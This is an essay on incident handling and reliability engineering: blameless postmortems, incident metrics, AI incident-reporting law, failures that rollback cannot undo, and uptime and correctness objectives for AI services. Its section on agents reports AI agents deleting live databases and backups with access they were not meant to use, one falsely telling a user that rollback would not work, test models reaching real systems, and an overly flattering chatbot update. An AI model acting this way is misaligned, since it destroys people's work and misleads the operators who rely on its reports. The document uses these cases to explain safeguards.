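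Coincidences can also seem more remarkable than they are. Suppose the gateway lacks 14% of its capacity on one day in 20, carries Teams traffic on one day in 50, and has a heavy American peak on five days in seven. If these conditions are unrelated, all three occur together on about one day in 1,400, or roughly once every four years. But if a company's systems contain 100 hidden defects, each triggered by a different, equally rare combination of conditions, one of those combinations will occur every two weeks on average. Most would do little damage, though an occasional serious one would be no surprise. This is close to what Perrow meant by a normal accident.

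The ordinary-day check answers part of the objection because it can show that an outage was not a system accident. Google's report describes several flaws, including missing error handling, blank fields and instant replication, but the check still attributes the outage to one bad change. The check also depends less on how surprising a coincidence seems, since engineers can often recreate the conditions in a test.

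Another safeguard is to make a prediction before the explanation comes out. On the day of a Verizon outage, Hochstein (2026), in *Verizon outage report predictions*, guessed that it involved planned maintenance, because the last four major telecom outages he had read about all did. He was thinking especially of one at Optus in Australia, which happened during one of 18 planned firewall upgrades, after 15 had gone well. Unlike an explanation after the fact, a prediction can turn out to be wrong. But this one was fairly safe, because a large phone company probably has maintenance under way somewhere on most days. Comparing how much maintenance is under way on days with and without outages would be more informative.

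Hindsight can also make a system accident look like carelessness. One commenter found the AWS flaw obvious and was surprised that nobody had caught it. Entropic Thoughts replies that almost any flaw is obvious once someone explains it, and that the hard part is knowing which of many flaws deserves attention. The post then applies STPA to Amazon's description of the system. The unsafe actions it lists include deleting an active plan and activating a deleted one. It also notes that the Planner gets no feedback from the Enactors. The post estimates that the analysis would take about two hours.

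This is weak evidence that Amazon would have found the flaw in time, because the author already knew about the outage and examined only the parts involved in it. But it does raise a question about Perrow's definition, because an interaction can be unanticipated even if someone could have anticipated it. If a short analysis would have revealed the interaction, the outage was still a system accident, but an avoidable one.

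A blind test would separate hindsight from evidence better than any of these arguments. Microsoft could take its records of capacity, traffic and recent changes from the hour before the collapse, mix them with records from 50 uneventful days, and ask engineers who don't know the dates to pick out the dangerous one. If they did no better than chance, the conditions did look ordinary to the people watching them. If most of them picked the right day, the warning signs were clear enough that Microsoft could have acted on them and prevented the outage.

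## Learning from incidents without blame

Logs usually show which command an engineer ran before an outage, but not what the engineer expected it to do. Investigators have to ask, and an engineer who expects punishment has good reason to say little. The company then can't correct whatever made the command seem sensible, and the next engineer may run it too. This is the argument for the blameless postmortem, a written review used to identify conditions to change without punishing the people involved.

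### How the idea reached software companies

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's 2016 SRE book, traces the practice to healthcare and avionics. Organizations in such fields often aim for a "just culture", meant to balance safety with accountability. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker said that Americans typically treat just culture as a way to hold employees accountable without cutting off safety information.

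Dekker's article *Just culture* (2009) argues that the critical question is who gets to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. In his view, culpability is not a fixed property of an act. People can describe the same incident as a training problem or as the result of organizational pressure, and each description leads to different remedies. Dekker prefers accountability that focuses on what should change rather than on whom to punish.

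John Allspaw applied these ideas to software in 2012, when he worked at the online marketplace Etsy. His Kitchen Soap post *Learning from Failure at Etsy* describes a cycle in which a company punishes an engineer, other engineers stop volunteering details, managers lose track of how people really work, and hidden flaws remain until the next failure. He asks investigators to assume that an engineer's action made sense to them at the time, because otherwise they would not have taken it. Engineers still have to account for what they did and help prevent a repeat.

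Google's book cites Allspaw's post and turns the assumption into a rule that reviewers presume everyone had good intentions and acted properly on the information they had. This presumption helps an investigator decide what to ask next, but it isn't always true, so a company still needs a separate process for sabotage or theft.

### Running the review

Google's teams decide in advance which events require a review. Common triggers are downtime above a set limit, any loss of data, a rollback or other intervention by the engineer on call, a slow recovery, and a failure that monitoring did not detect. Anyone with a stake in the incident can also ask for a review.

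Rules that trigger a review only after harm leave out near misses. Nash (2022) describes one at the software company GitLab in *Tales From The VOID*. An engineer noticed that a test server couldn't reconnect to the system that programs use to find one another. A security certificate had expired, and the team had lost the key it needed to issue another. The live service kept working only because its connections were already open. Any interruption would have made the servers reject every new connection. Users noticed nothing, so a rule based on downtime would not have triggered a review.

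Google gives each postmortem one owner, with everyone involved in the incident contributing. Etsy also appoints a facilitator who had no part in the incident and who speaks beforehand with the people most likely to be blamed. Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg (2016), in *Debriefing Facilitation Guide*, set out roughly this procedure:

1. The people closest to the event draft a timeline from chat logs, graphs and records of commands.
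2. Everyone named in the timeline goes through it together, which takes 35 to 40 minutes of an hour's meeting.
3. At each decision, the facilitator asks what the person saw, expected and considered.
4. Participants write down ideas for fixes but keep them until the timeline is finished.
5. About two working days later, a small group decides which fixes are worth making.

The facilitator asks "how" more than "why", because "why" tends to make people defend themselves. If someone says a server was broken, the facilitator asks how they could tell. Going through events in order also reduces hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, but can't remove it because everyone in the room knows what happened.

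Etsy (2016) describes an example based on notes from a real meeting. An engineer whose change had caused a nine-minute outage apologized for not paying attention, and the group was ready to record "engineer error". The facilitator instead asked the engineer to retrace the steps before the release, and the engineer showed the group the page of test results. The page listed eight failed tests, but most people in the room read the 8 as a 0. The small italic font put slashes through its zeros, which made the two digits look alike, and telling the engineer to be more careful would not have fixed that.

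### Actions that someone finishes

Google's *Example Postmortem* describes an imaginary outage of a search engine for Shakespeare's works. After a new sonnet is discovered, traffic increases 88-fold, and many people search for a word that appears in none of the known works. Each of these searches takes up one of the program's limited slots for open files, called file descriptors, and never releases it. The servers run out of slots and crash, and the service is down for 66 minutes. The timeline names the engineer for most actions, but not the person who made a capacity calculation that was wrong by a factor of ten.

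The review lists nine actions. A strong one is to plug the file descriptor leak in the search ranking subsystem. It addresses a specific fault, has an owner and a tracking number, and is easy to check by searching repeatedly for missing words and counting the open files. A weak one is to "investigate" running the indexing job continuously. It also has an owner and a tracking number, but no criterion for when the investigation is finished. A better version might be "by 15 November, make new texts searchable within 30 minutes of their arrival". None of the nine actions has a due date, though a freeze on releases has an end date. Two of the six unfinished actions have no tracking number.

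*Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) explains how Google tries to make sure teams complete the actions listed in postmortems. Every incident that users noticed must produce at least one action in the top two of four priority levels. Teams compare the number of actions opened and closed, set targets for closing them, and review important ones with directors. Owners should openly close actions they will never have time for. Completing an action doesn't prove that it helped, but engineers can test this by causing the same fault again in a controlled experiment.

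The three write that lack of follow-up is the most common failing in the thousands of reviews Google has conducted. Urgent actions close faster than minor ones on average, but urgent actions that remain open have been open almost as long as minor ones. This suggests that an urgent repair not finished in its first few weeks gets little more attention than a trivial one. They don't report what share of actions teams complete.

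### Evidence that blamelessness helps

The first part of the argument, that fear reduces reporting, has the best evidence. In a 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, the organizational researcher Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected well-led units to make fewer errors, but they had higher recorded rates. Staff in those units were more willing to discuss mistakes, which probably explains the difference. But the sample was small, and nobody knew the true number of errors, so the open units may actually have made more.

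Aviation provides a more direct test. In 1997, freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). A 2001 law then made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive, and a paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, described a clear improvement in reporting after two years. In the Netherlands, prosecutors brought a case against three air traffic controllers after an airliner abandoned its take-off to avoid an aircraft crossing the runway. The court did not punish them, but reports from controllers fell by 50%, according to Moxon in FlightGlobal. Neither country had a comparison group, but Danish reporting followed the change in legal protection both times.

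There is much less evidence that candour leads to fewer outages. Google credits its postmortems with reducing outages but gives no figures. Its later workbook, in a chapter also called *Postmortem Culture*, describes one supporting case. A program for retiring machines ran twice on the same group. The second time, it found no machines left to retire and produced an empty list, which another program treated as "all machines". Within minutes, the software had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. A similar incident three years later did far less damage, and Google credits the actions from the first review.

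That is a single case chosen by the company that promotes the method. The lesson also didn't spread far. In February 2026, a Cloudflare clean-up job mishandled an empty value in much the same way, years after Google published its account.

### Why average repair time misleads

Companies often track mean time to repair (MTTR), the average length of their incidents, to see whether they are improving. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, argues against this practice using the VOID, a database that then held almost 10,000 public incident reports from 613 organizations. Most incidents are short and a few are extremely long, so the long ones dominate the average.

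One incident in the database lasted 116 hours because a company was updating some logs, and nobody was worried about it. If a team had that incident and nine others of 30 minutes each in one quarter, its incidents would last 12.05 hours on average. If the next quarter it had nine incidents of 15 minutes each and a harmless one of 120 hours, the average would rise to 12.2 hours, even though the team resolved nine of its ten incidents in half the time.

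Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, tested the problem by simulating shorter incidents, using real data from three companies, and checking whether the average revealed the improvement. The average got worse in 38%, 40% and 20% of the simulations, according to figures quoted in Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for*. The company with the 20% result had by far the most incidents, as one would expect if random variation is the cause. Nash repeated the test with about 7,000 incidents and got the wrong answer about a third of the time. She also found essentially no correlation between how long incidents lasted and how severe they were.

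Nash suggests counting how many people and teams an incident involves, how many near misses a company finds, and how many people read the reviews. In a 12,000-person organization at IBM, 85 to 100 people attended each monthly meeting about incidents. Such figures measure interest but not whether anyone changed anything. According to the *Incident metrics pulse guide*, some companies measure learning by counting completed postmortems, a practice that rewards them for producing documents. It would be more useful to count how many new incidents involve a condition that an earlier review identified, and in how many of those cases an action from that review was unfinished.

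### The dispute over root causes

Google's books tell reviewers to look for root causes, and Google's example suggests finding them by asking "why" five times. Etsy's guide tells facilitators not to look for causes at all. In her slides on the VOID, Nash calls a root cause an artificial stopping point that can lead to blame, because the search often stops at a person.

In practice, Google and Etsy differ less than this suggests. Google expects several root causes, and Lunney and colleagues advise against ending the chain of "whys" with a human. The companies disagree more about what a review is for. Google's workbook calls a postmortem without actions ineffective. At Etsy, a meeting succeeds if at least one person learns something that will affect their work and at least half would attend another. Etsy's standard is very easy to meet, but Google's may push people to invent fixes, such as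 adding one more graph to a dashboard that is already hard to read. Etsy's two-day delay is a good compromise if the group must then either assign an action or record why it chose to do nothing.

Avoiding the words "root cause" doesn't guarantee a better investigation. *The Verica Open Incident Database* reports that root cause analysis is in decline. But the database contains public reports, so companies may have changed only what they call the analysis in public.

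Surfing Complexity's *Telling the wrong story* discusses two official reports whose language still suggests that people were at fault. One blamed an Optus outage that blocked emergency calls in Australia on "a lack of disciplined adherence to procedure". The other criticized the Canadian company Rogers for rating a risky network change as "low" risk. But Rogers used a formula that lowered the rating after earlier steps had succeeded. Calling this "poor risk assessment" makes it sound like someone's mistake, but the formula is something the company can change.

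### Whether it protects managers

Blameless reviews may protect managers more than engineers. A review that attributes an outage to "the process" can leave out who cut the testing budget. Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* gives the example of a vice president who says someone must have known a change was a bad idea and asks why nobody listened to that person. It recommends replying with a general question about what warning signs there were and why people might have dismissed them. Such a question keeps engineers talking, but it also shields whoever dismissed the warning, who may well have been a manager.

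Dekker's question about who draws the line also applies here. Managers who choose which incidents to review, who runs the meeting and which actions to fund can keep their own decisions out of the review. Reviewers should examine those decisions in the same way, by asking what a manager knew when postponing a repair and what pressures made that seem reasonable. Some of the resulting actions should then belong to managers. In the third edition of *Just Culture*, Dekker contrasts retributive accountability, in which people ask who broke which rule, with restorative accountability, in which they ask who was hurt, what they need and who must provide it. The person who must provide it often controls a budget.

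### Compulsory reports on AI incidents

Companies choose whether to hold a blameless review, but some AI developers must now report serious incidents to governments. The EU AI Act has required this since August 2025 for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, gives the details. The Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk uses of AI, which take effect later. California's SB 53 has required incident reports from developers of the most advanced models since January 2026.

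| | Blameless review | EU rules for general-purpose models | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Limits the company sets | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious security breach | Catastrophic harm, injury from stolen weights or loss of control, or certain cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| **Deadline** | Set by the company | 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
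| **Content** | Timeline, conditions and actions | Chain of events, root cause analysis and response | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
| **Main reader** | The company's staff | The EU's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| **Largest fine** | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

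An SB 53 report can alert officials to a danger, but other developers are unlikely to learn how to avoid it from a short description. The EU report is closer to a full postmortem. Both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, although SB 53's rule on deception can cover an incident that hurt nobody.

Legal risk gives companies a reason to write less. Both laws limit public access to the reports, but neither offers the immunity that Denmark gave people who reported. California can also fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework, so an honest account of an incident could be used as evidence against the developer. Its lawyers would have good reason to remove any sentence that describes a missed step.

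The effect may be weaker than in aviation, because the Danish and Dutch reports came from individuals who feared personal consequences, while these laws fine companies. A developer that hides an incident also risks a fine, and SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers. It's too early to measure the result, since California's first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027.

Denmark's experience suggests that people will report candidly even when reporting is compulsory, if the law limits how the authorities can use the reports. Legislators could require companies to report the basic facts of an incident but bar the authorities from using the companies' internal analysis to penalise them. The protection would have to be narrow, because injured people may need the same information to win compensation. For near misses, Britain already has a model in CHIRP, which Google describes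 in its comparison with other industries. CHIRP takes confidential reports from aviation and maritime workers and publishes analyses of them in newsletters. A similar service for AI could collect cases in which a safeguard stopped a model just in time, since developers otherwise have little reason to share them.

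## Handling failures that rollback cannot undo

Incident reviews help a company avoid repeating a failure, but they come too late to help the people it harmed, and rollback may not help them either. Rollback returns a service to an earlier version of its code, configuration or model, which changes what the service does next. It doesn't correct data the faulty version wrote, take back information someone has read, or reverse actions outside the service. If a bad system prompt causes a flight-booking assistant to buy 500 wrong tickets, restoring the old prompt prevents more wrong purchases but doesn't cancel the 500 it already bought.

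*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents. Operators can always return an agent's context, the text it works from, to an earlier point by deleting whatever came later, but they can only partly restore the outside world, depending on what the agent did there.

### Five kinds of lasting failure

In 1987, the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described an approach to this problem called the saga, which *POLAR* (2026) traces into current agent systems. A saga divides a long task into steps and gives each step a compensating action that counteracts it. If software has booked a flight and a hotel but can't rent a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

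*Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. Someone who sends a mistaken notification can compensate by sending a cancellation, though people may already have acted on the first message. The paper's examples of irreversible actions are deleting an account's archive and completing a financial settlement. An action's class can depend on the surrounding system, since a company with a good backup can restore a deleted archive.

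Failures that outlast a rollback fall into five kinds, and one incident can belong to several of them.

| Kind of failure | What rollback leaves behind | What can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or corrupted data | Records that the faulty version deleted or changed | Restoring a backup and re-entering what it lacks |
| Disclosure | Information that someone has read or copied | Changing exposed passwords and warning the people affected |
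| External action | A trade, payment or message | A refund, a correction or an opposite trade |
| Unreachable device | A machine that crashes before it can download the fix | Repair by hand |
| Released copy | Software or model weights on other people's machines | Publishing a corrected version and asking people to switch |

### Recovery tests that damaged live systems

Workday runs payroll and personnel software for more than 11,500 organizations. On Friday 13 November 2026, it was checking maintenance at its disaster recovery site, a spare copy of the service. Services there "unexpectedly connected to Production databases" and left data inconsistent, according to a Workday notice quoted in Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026). Workday took the system offline at about 5:15 p.m. Eastern time. A spokesperson said service was back by 11 a.m. on Saturday, nearly 18 hours later.

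Workday has not said how many customers lost access. Hochstein found no public report from the company, so the main evidence is the notice, which customers passed on. The notice names one data centre, but the spokesperson mentioned two.

Disconnecting the recovery site would not have repaired the inconsistent records. Restoring the databases from a backup made before the fault would have erased any correct entries customers had made since. Employees couldn't clock in or out during the outage, so no backup contained those hours. Digital Matters advised employers to check timesheets for both days before the next payroll.

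Oracle, which sells similar software, rehearses recovery at least once a year and keeps the tests separate from customers' live databases, according to its *Disaster Recovery Testing*. Workday's word "unexpectedly" suggests that it also believed its tests were separate from live databases, so a company has to test that separation as well as the recovery.

The American broker Knight Capital had made a related mistake in October 2011. It used test data for a weekend recovery exercise, and one trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the US stock market regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013). Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the system involved, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

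### Trades that outlasted the faulty code

A technician at Knight Capital missed one of eight servers while installing code for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a marker on each order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. On the missed server, the flag still switched on Power Peg. Knight had also moved the code that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, so the server kept buying and selling. On 1 August 2012, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

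Knight's engineers made things worse by rolling back the code without also rolling back its inputs. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which activated Power Peg in the old code, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

After stopping the software, Knight was left with unintended purchases of about $3.5 billion of shares and unintended sales of $3.15 billion. Compensating for these trades cost it more than $460 million, or about 7% of their combined value. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

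An automatic limit would have helped more than a better rollback. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, and at that pace a working limit would have stopped the trading in less than a second.

### Machines that could not receive the fix

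CrowdStrike released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and reverted it only 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had by then reached about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the world total.

The update contained a rule that used 21 pieces of input, but the security software on each machine supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so the mismatch had never mattered. The new rule made the software look for a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

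Machines that connected after 05:27 were safe. But CrowdStrike's software loads early in start-up, so many affected machines crashed again before they could download the correction, and people had to repair them by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 years of full-time work.

CrowdStrike reported that on 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of its Windows installations online was about 99% of the number before the update. That count includes machines that never crashed, so it doesn't mean that 99% of the damaged machines were working again. The count also normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

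CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for such updates. A device could also keep the previous file and return to it after, say, three failed starts, but an attacker who could cause three crashes could then bring back an older, weaker set of rules.

### Information that someone has already seen

In 2025, attackers obtained credentials belonging to Drift, a sales tool, and used them to search the customer records of companies that had connected Drift to Salesforce. Workday, one of those companies, said the attackers could see only "a very small subset" of its information in Salesforce, such as business contacts and basic details of support cases, but gave no count. It urged all its customers to change any credentials they had shared in a support case.

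After a privacy breach, a company can tell people what others may know about them, but it can't make the information private again. Changing a password makes the stolen copy useless, but there is no equivalent fix for a name, a medical record or a private message. This is why Google assigns an error budget of zero to privacy breaches, among other losses.

### Agents that deleted live data

AI agents have caused several losses of the first kind. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a freeze on changes. It then told Lemkin that rollback would not work, but rollback restored the data. Operators therefore should not rely on an agent's claims about what they can recover.

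The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* reports that on 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, reportedly running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had found an access key in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete stored data.

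PocketOS rented its storage from Railway, which later recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that deletions made through its website, which people normally use, could be undone for 48 hours, but deletions made by programs, including agents, took effect at once. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out either kind of deletion.

In November 2026, Claude deleted a University of Chicago law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes when asked to renumber pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the professor recovered the files only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a television show's finished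 season weeks before release, destroying months of work and leaving the show unable to air.

Agents can also do damage faster than anyone can react. Claude Code, a version of Claude for programming, allegedly deleted about 466 files a second in a case described in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. Cross writes that Claude Code was told to change only a test copy, but a link between folders led it to the real files.

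These cases show how such losses happen but not how often. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did harm with no attacker involved, but nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely over the same period. Cyera also sells protection against such harm, and many of the accounts come from the users who lost the data.

### Effects that remain after a model is corrected

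Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Correcting the configuration protects later tests but doesn't undo the entry. Only the owners of those systems can check them fully for damage, so the developer has to tell them what happened. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Deleting such a package from the repository doesn't remove it from machines that have already installed it.

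A chatbot can also affect people who take its advice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. Suppose a service holds 500 million conversations a day and a faulty update gives dangerous advice in one of every million. If the developer withdraws the update after three days, users have already received dangerous advice in 1,500 conversations. To warn them, the developer needs records of those conversations, which privacy rules may require it to delete.

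Developers have the least control over open weights, which they publish for anyone to download. They can remove the weights from their own website and release a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it and pass it on. Weights shared only with selected people can also spread this way. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, someone posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

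This permanence also benefits users of open weights, who don't lose the model when a company has an outage or discontinues it. A developer who wants both openness and a chance to correct mistakes can first offer a model through its own servers, where rollback still works, and publish the weights later. The delay gives people time to find faults, but the developer still can't recall the weights if someone finds a fault after publication.

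### Preparing before anything goes wrong

Because repair is uncertain, most of the work has to come before the failure:

1. **Mark the actions that are hard to undo.** The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker label it "destructive". *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that this label doesn't tell an operator how to reverse the action, who may do so, what it would cost or how long the option lasts. The standard also warns operators not to trust labels from unknown sources.
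2. **Delay the action or do it in stages.** A 48-hour wait before permanent deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. A limit on the number or value of actions keeps a mistake small.
3. **Require confirmation from a person.** The request should show what will change and which effects will be permanent.
4. **Keep separate backups and rehearse restoring them.** The agent's access key must not work on the backups.
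5. **Plan compensating actions.** For each external action, the team writes down the refund, correction or cancellation that would follow a mistake, and who can order it.

*NaSh* (2025) proposes building some of this into the services that agents use. Each service would return an "undo context" with its answer, describing how to reverse the action and by when. If an agent books a flight it can cancel for two hours and a hotel it can cancel for 24 hours, it can undo the whole trip for only two hours.

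*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for undoing effects outside the agent were even rarer.

### An agent with permission to delete records

Suppose a company with 200,000 customer records has an agent that deletes closed accounts, usually about 40 a night. One night, a change in the date format leads the agent to select 30,000 accounts, most of them active.

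The agent's access key lets it mark accounts for deletion but not erase them. Marked accounts stop working, and a separate program erases them after seven days. The agent may mark up to 100 accounts a night, a limit enforced by software it cannot change, so it has to ask an employee to approve marking the 30,000 accounts. The request shows the usual number of accounts beside the new one, 20 randomly chosen accounts with their last login dates, and the date the deletion becomes permanent.

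If the employee approves it anyway, the software marks 300 accounts and waits a day. Some of those customers will complain before the other 29,700 accounts stop working, and the company can unmark the 300. If this also fails and the program erases the records, engineers copy the missing ones from a backup in a separate account. They don't restore the whole database, because that would overwrite changes other customers had made since the backup.

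Deleting an account also cancels the customer's subscription and sends a farewell email. The company should delay both until the seven days are over, since it can't recall an email. If some emails have already gone out, it sends a correction and asks those customers whether they want to resume their subscriptions.

These safeguards work much better against large mistakes than small ones. If a fault makes 2% of a large batch wrong, all 20 examples will look correct about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and the employee will probably approve the batch. The request would need about 150 examples to have a 95% chance of including a wrong one. A fault that adds one active account to each night's 40 would never reach the limit, so the company would depend on each affected customer complaining within seven days.

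Rehearsing a restore shows whether the backup is readable and how much data it is missing. If the company makes a backup at midnight and loses records at 6 p.m., the backup is missing 18 hours of changes. Engineers can recover them only if the company keeps a separate log of every change.

### What the safeguards cost

The seven-day wait delays deletion by a week for customers who want their data erased, and copies may stay in backups for months. Keeping this data protects against accidental loss but increases the risk of disclosure. Restoring an old backup can also bring back records that customers had rightly deleted, so the company needs a list of deletions to repeat after the restore.

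Marking records creates a new state that every other program has to recognize. A billing program that ignores the mark will charge customers whose accounts no longer work. A delay is also useful only if someone is watching, as Google found when its quota program delayed a harmful cut for weeks without notifying anyone.

Confirmation takes time and becomes less useful if people get too many requests. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer will see a mistake about once every 20 days and may have stopped reading the requests by then. The company should require approval only for actions that are large or hard to undo.

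Compensating actions can also fail. If a refund program stops halfway and starts again, it may pay some customers twice. Task-State Governance warns against misleading undo buttons and recommends showing users beforehand which effects will remain.

None of these delays should apply to the control that stops the system. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market, and its engineers looked for the fault while the software kept trading. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the software traded.

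## Setting objectives for an AI service's availability and correctness

An AI service can go down like any website, and engineers can set an availability objective for it in the usual way. But it can also promptly return a wrong answer, which its logs record as a successful request. A chatbot could therefore meet an availability objective of 99.9% while half of its answers were wrong.

### How available AI services are

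Anthropic (2026) reported that over the 90 days to 26 August 2026, its chatbot had 99.36% uptime and its API, through which other companies' programs use its models, had 99.46%. OpenAI (2026) reported higher uptime for December 2025 to March 2026.

| Service | Reported uptime | Equivalent downtime in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 99.36% | 13.8 hours |
| Claude API | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| ChatGPT | 99.91% | 1.9 hours |
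| OpenAI APIs | 99.99% | 13 minutes |

An objective of 99.9% allows about 2.2 hours of downtime in 90 days, so Anthropic's API would have used more than five times its error budget. That was still an improvement on the 90 days to late April, when its uptime was about 99.05%, which Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) calls substandard for business use. OpenAI's figures are older and average over all its models and types of customer. In July 2026, OpenAI had four disruptions in four days, according to The Next Web (2026).

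Uptime also depends on how a company counts partial failures. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to the model Claude Opus 4.8 failed over a period of 117 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Counting the whole period as downtime gives 117 minutes, while weighting it by the share of failed requests gives about 12. OpenAI counts a partial outage as 30% of a full one, which would give 35 minutes. Companies' uptime percentages are therefore comparable only if they use the same rule.

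An AI assistant's tools can fail while its model stays up. During the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026, many requests to Claude's Microsoft 365 email and calendar tools returned errors for more than 24 hours, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's status page doesn't list uptime separately for such tools, so a company that relies on them has to measure their availability itself.

### What goes wrong and how long repairs take

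*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 537 usable incident reports on eight services, taken from everything OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published on their status pages up to August 2024. The median incident took about an hour to resolve, but a few lasted more than a day and raised the mean to about three hours. Only 6% of the reports included a postmortem, so the study provides little evidence about causes. More incidents occurred during American working hours, which suggests that heavy use or releases contributed.

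Chu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude, which is true of the median time between incidents (2.04 days for ChatGPT and 1.74 for Claude) but not of the mean (4.01 days for ChatGPT and 4.79 for Claude). Chu and colleagues also found no correlation between outages at different companies, so a customer could use one company's model as a backup for another's. But both services can still be down at once. On 3 September 2026, outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped, and the companies have identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

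Microsoft's internal records say more about causes. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied the company's generative AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. They compared hundreds of thousands of these with incidents in other Microsoft services, and read a smaller set of severe ones closely. The causes of the severe incidents were fairly evenly spread:

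- infrastructure, such as worn-out accelerators: 27.2%
- configuration: 24.5%
- bugs in code: 21.5%
- mistakes by customers: 14.1%
- mistakes by operators: 12.7%

Repairs took 1.7 times as long on average as in Microsoft's other services. The study gives times only in relative units, but *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, a later study of 156 severe incidents at Microsoft, found that a quarter of the incidents in April 2025 took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and a quarter of those in May took more than 49 hours.

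In 14.5% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, the service returned an invalid answer without any error. Most of these answers were of poor quality, and the rest came from faulty content filters. People, including customers, reported 38.3% of all the generative AI incidents before any monitor detected them, compared with 13.7% in other services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which explains some of the difference, but ordinary monitors also can't detect a bad answer. All 156 incidents in the later study have an error code, so probably none of them involved users receiving wrong answers marked as successes.

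### Defining a correct answer

A chatbot writes poems and explains tax rules, and no single definition of "correct" covers both. A team therefore has to start with one task. For an assistant that searches for flights, it could count an answer as correct if it meets three conditions:

- Every price in the answer came from the search tool.
- The flights match the user's dates and airports.
- The search returned no cheaper flight that also matched.

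The team must also decide how to count refusals. A model that refuses every request scores 100% if refusals count as correct, but counting them as wrong gives developers a reason to make the model guess. The team can avoid both problems by leaving refusals out of the correctness rate and setting a separate limit on them.

The team next takes a random sample of real requests, since the questions developers invent are usually clearer than the ones users ask. It may want to grade more of the rare requests that matter most, and then has to weight the results by each type's share of traffic. Suppose 95% of requests are new searches and 5% are changes to existing bookings. The team grades 500 of each and finds that 97% of the searches and 80% of the changes are correct. Of the graded answers, 88.5% are correct, but the rate for the whole service is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 96.2%.

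Grading also requires a person or program to read users' conversations, so the team may need users' permission and should remove personal details first. If many users refuse, the sample may no longer represent all users.

### Grading the sample

Software tests are the cheapest way to grade answers. A short program can check every answer for prices that the search tool never supplied, but it can't tell whether an answer as a whole is misleading. People can judge that, though they are slow and sometimes disagree. Two people should grade some of the same answers, because frequent disagreement probably means the definition of "correct" is too vague.

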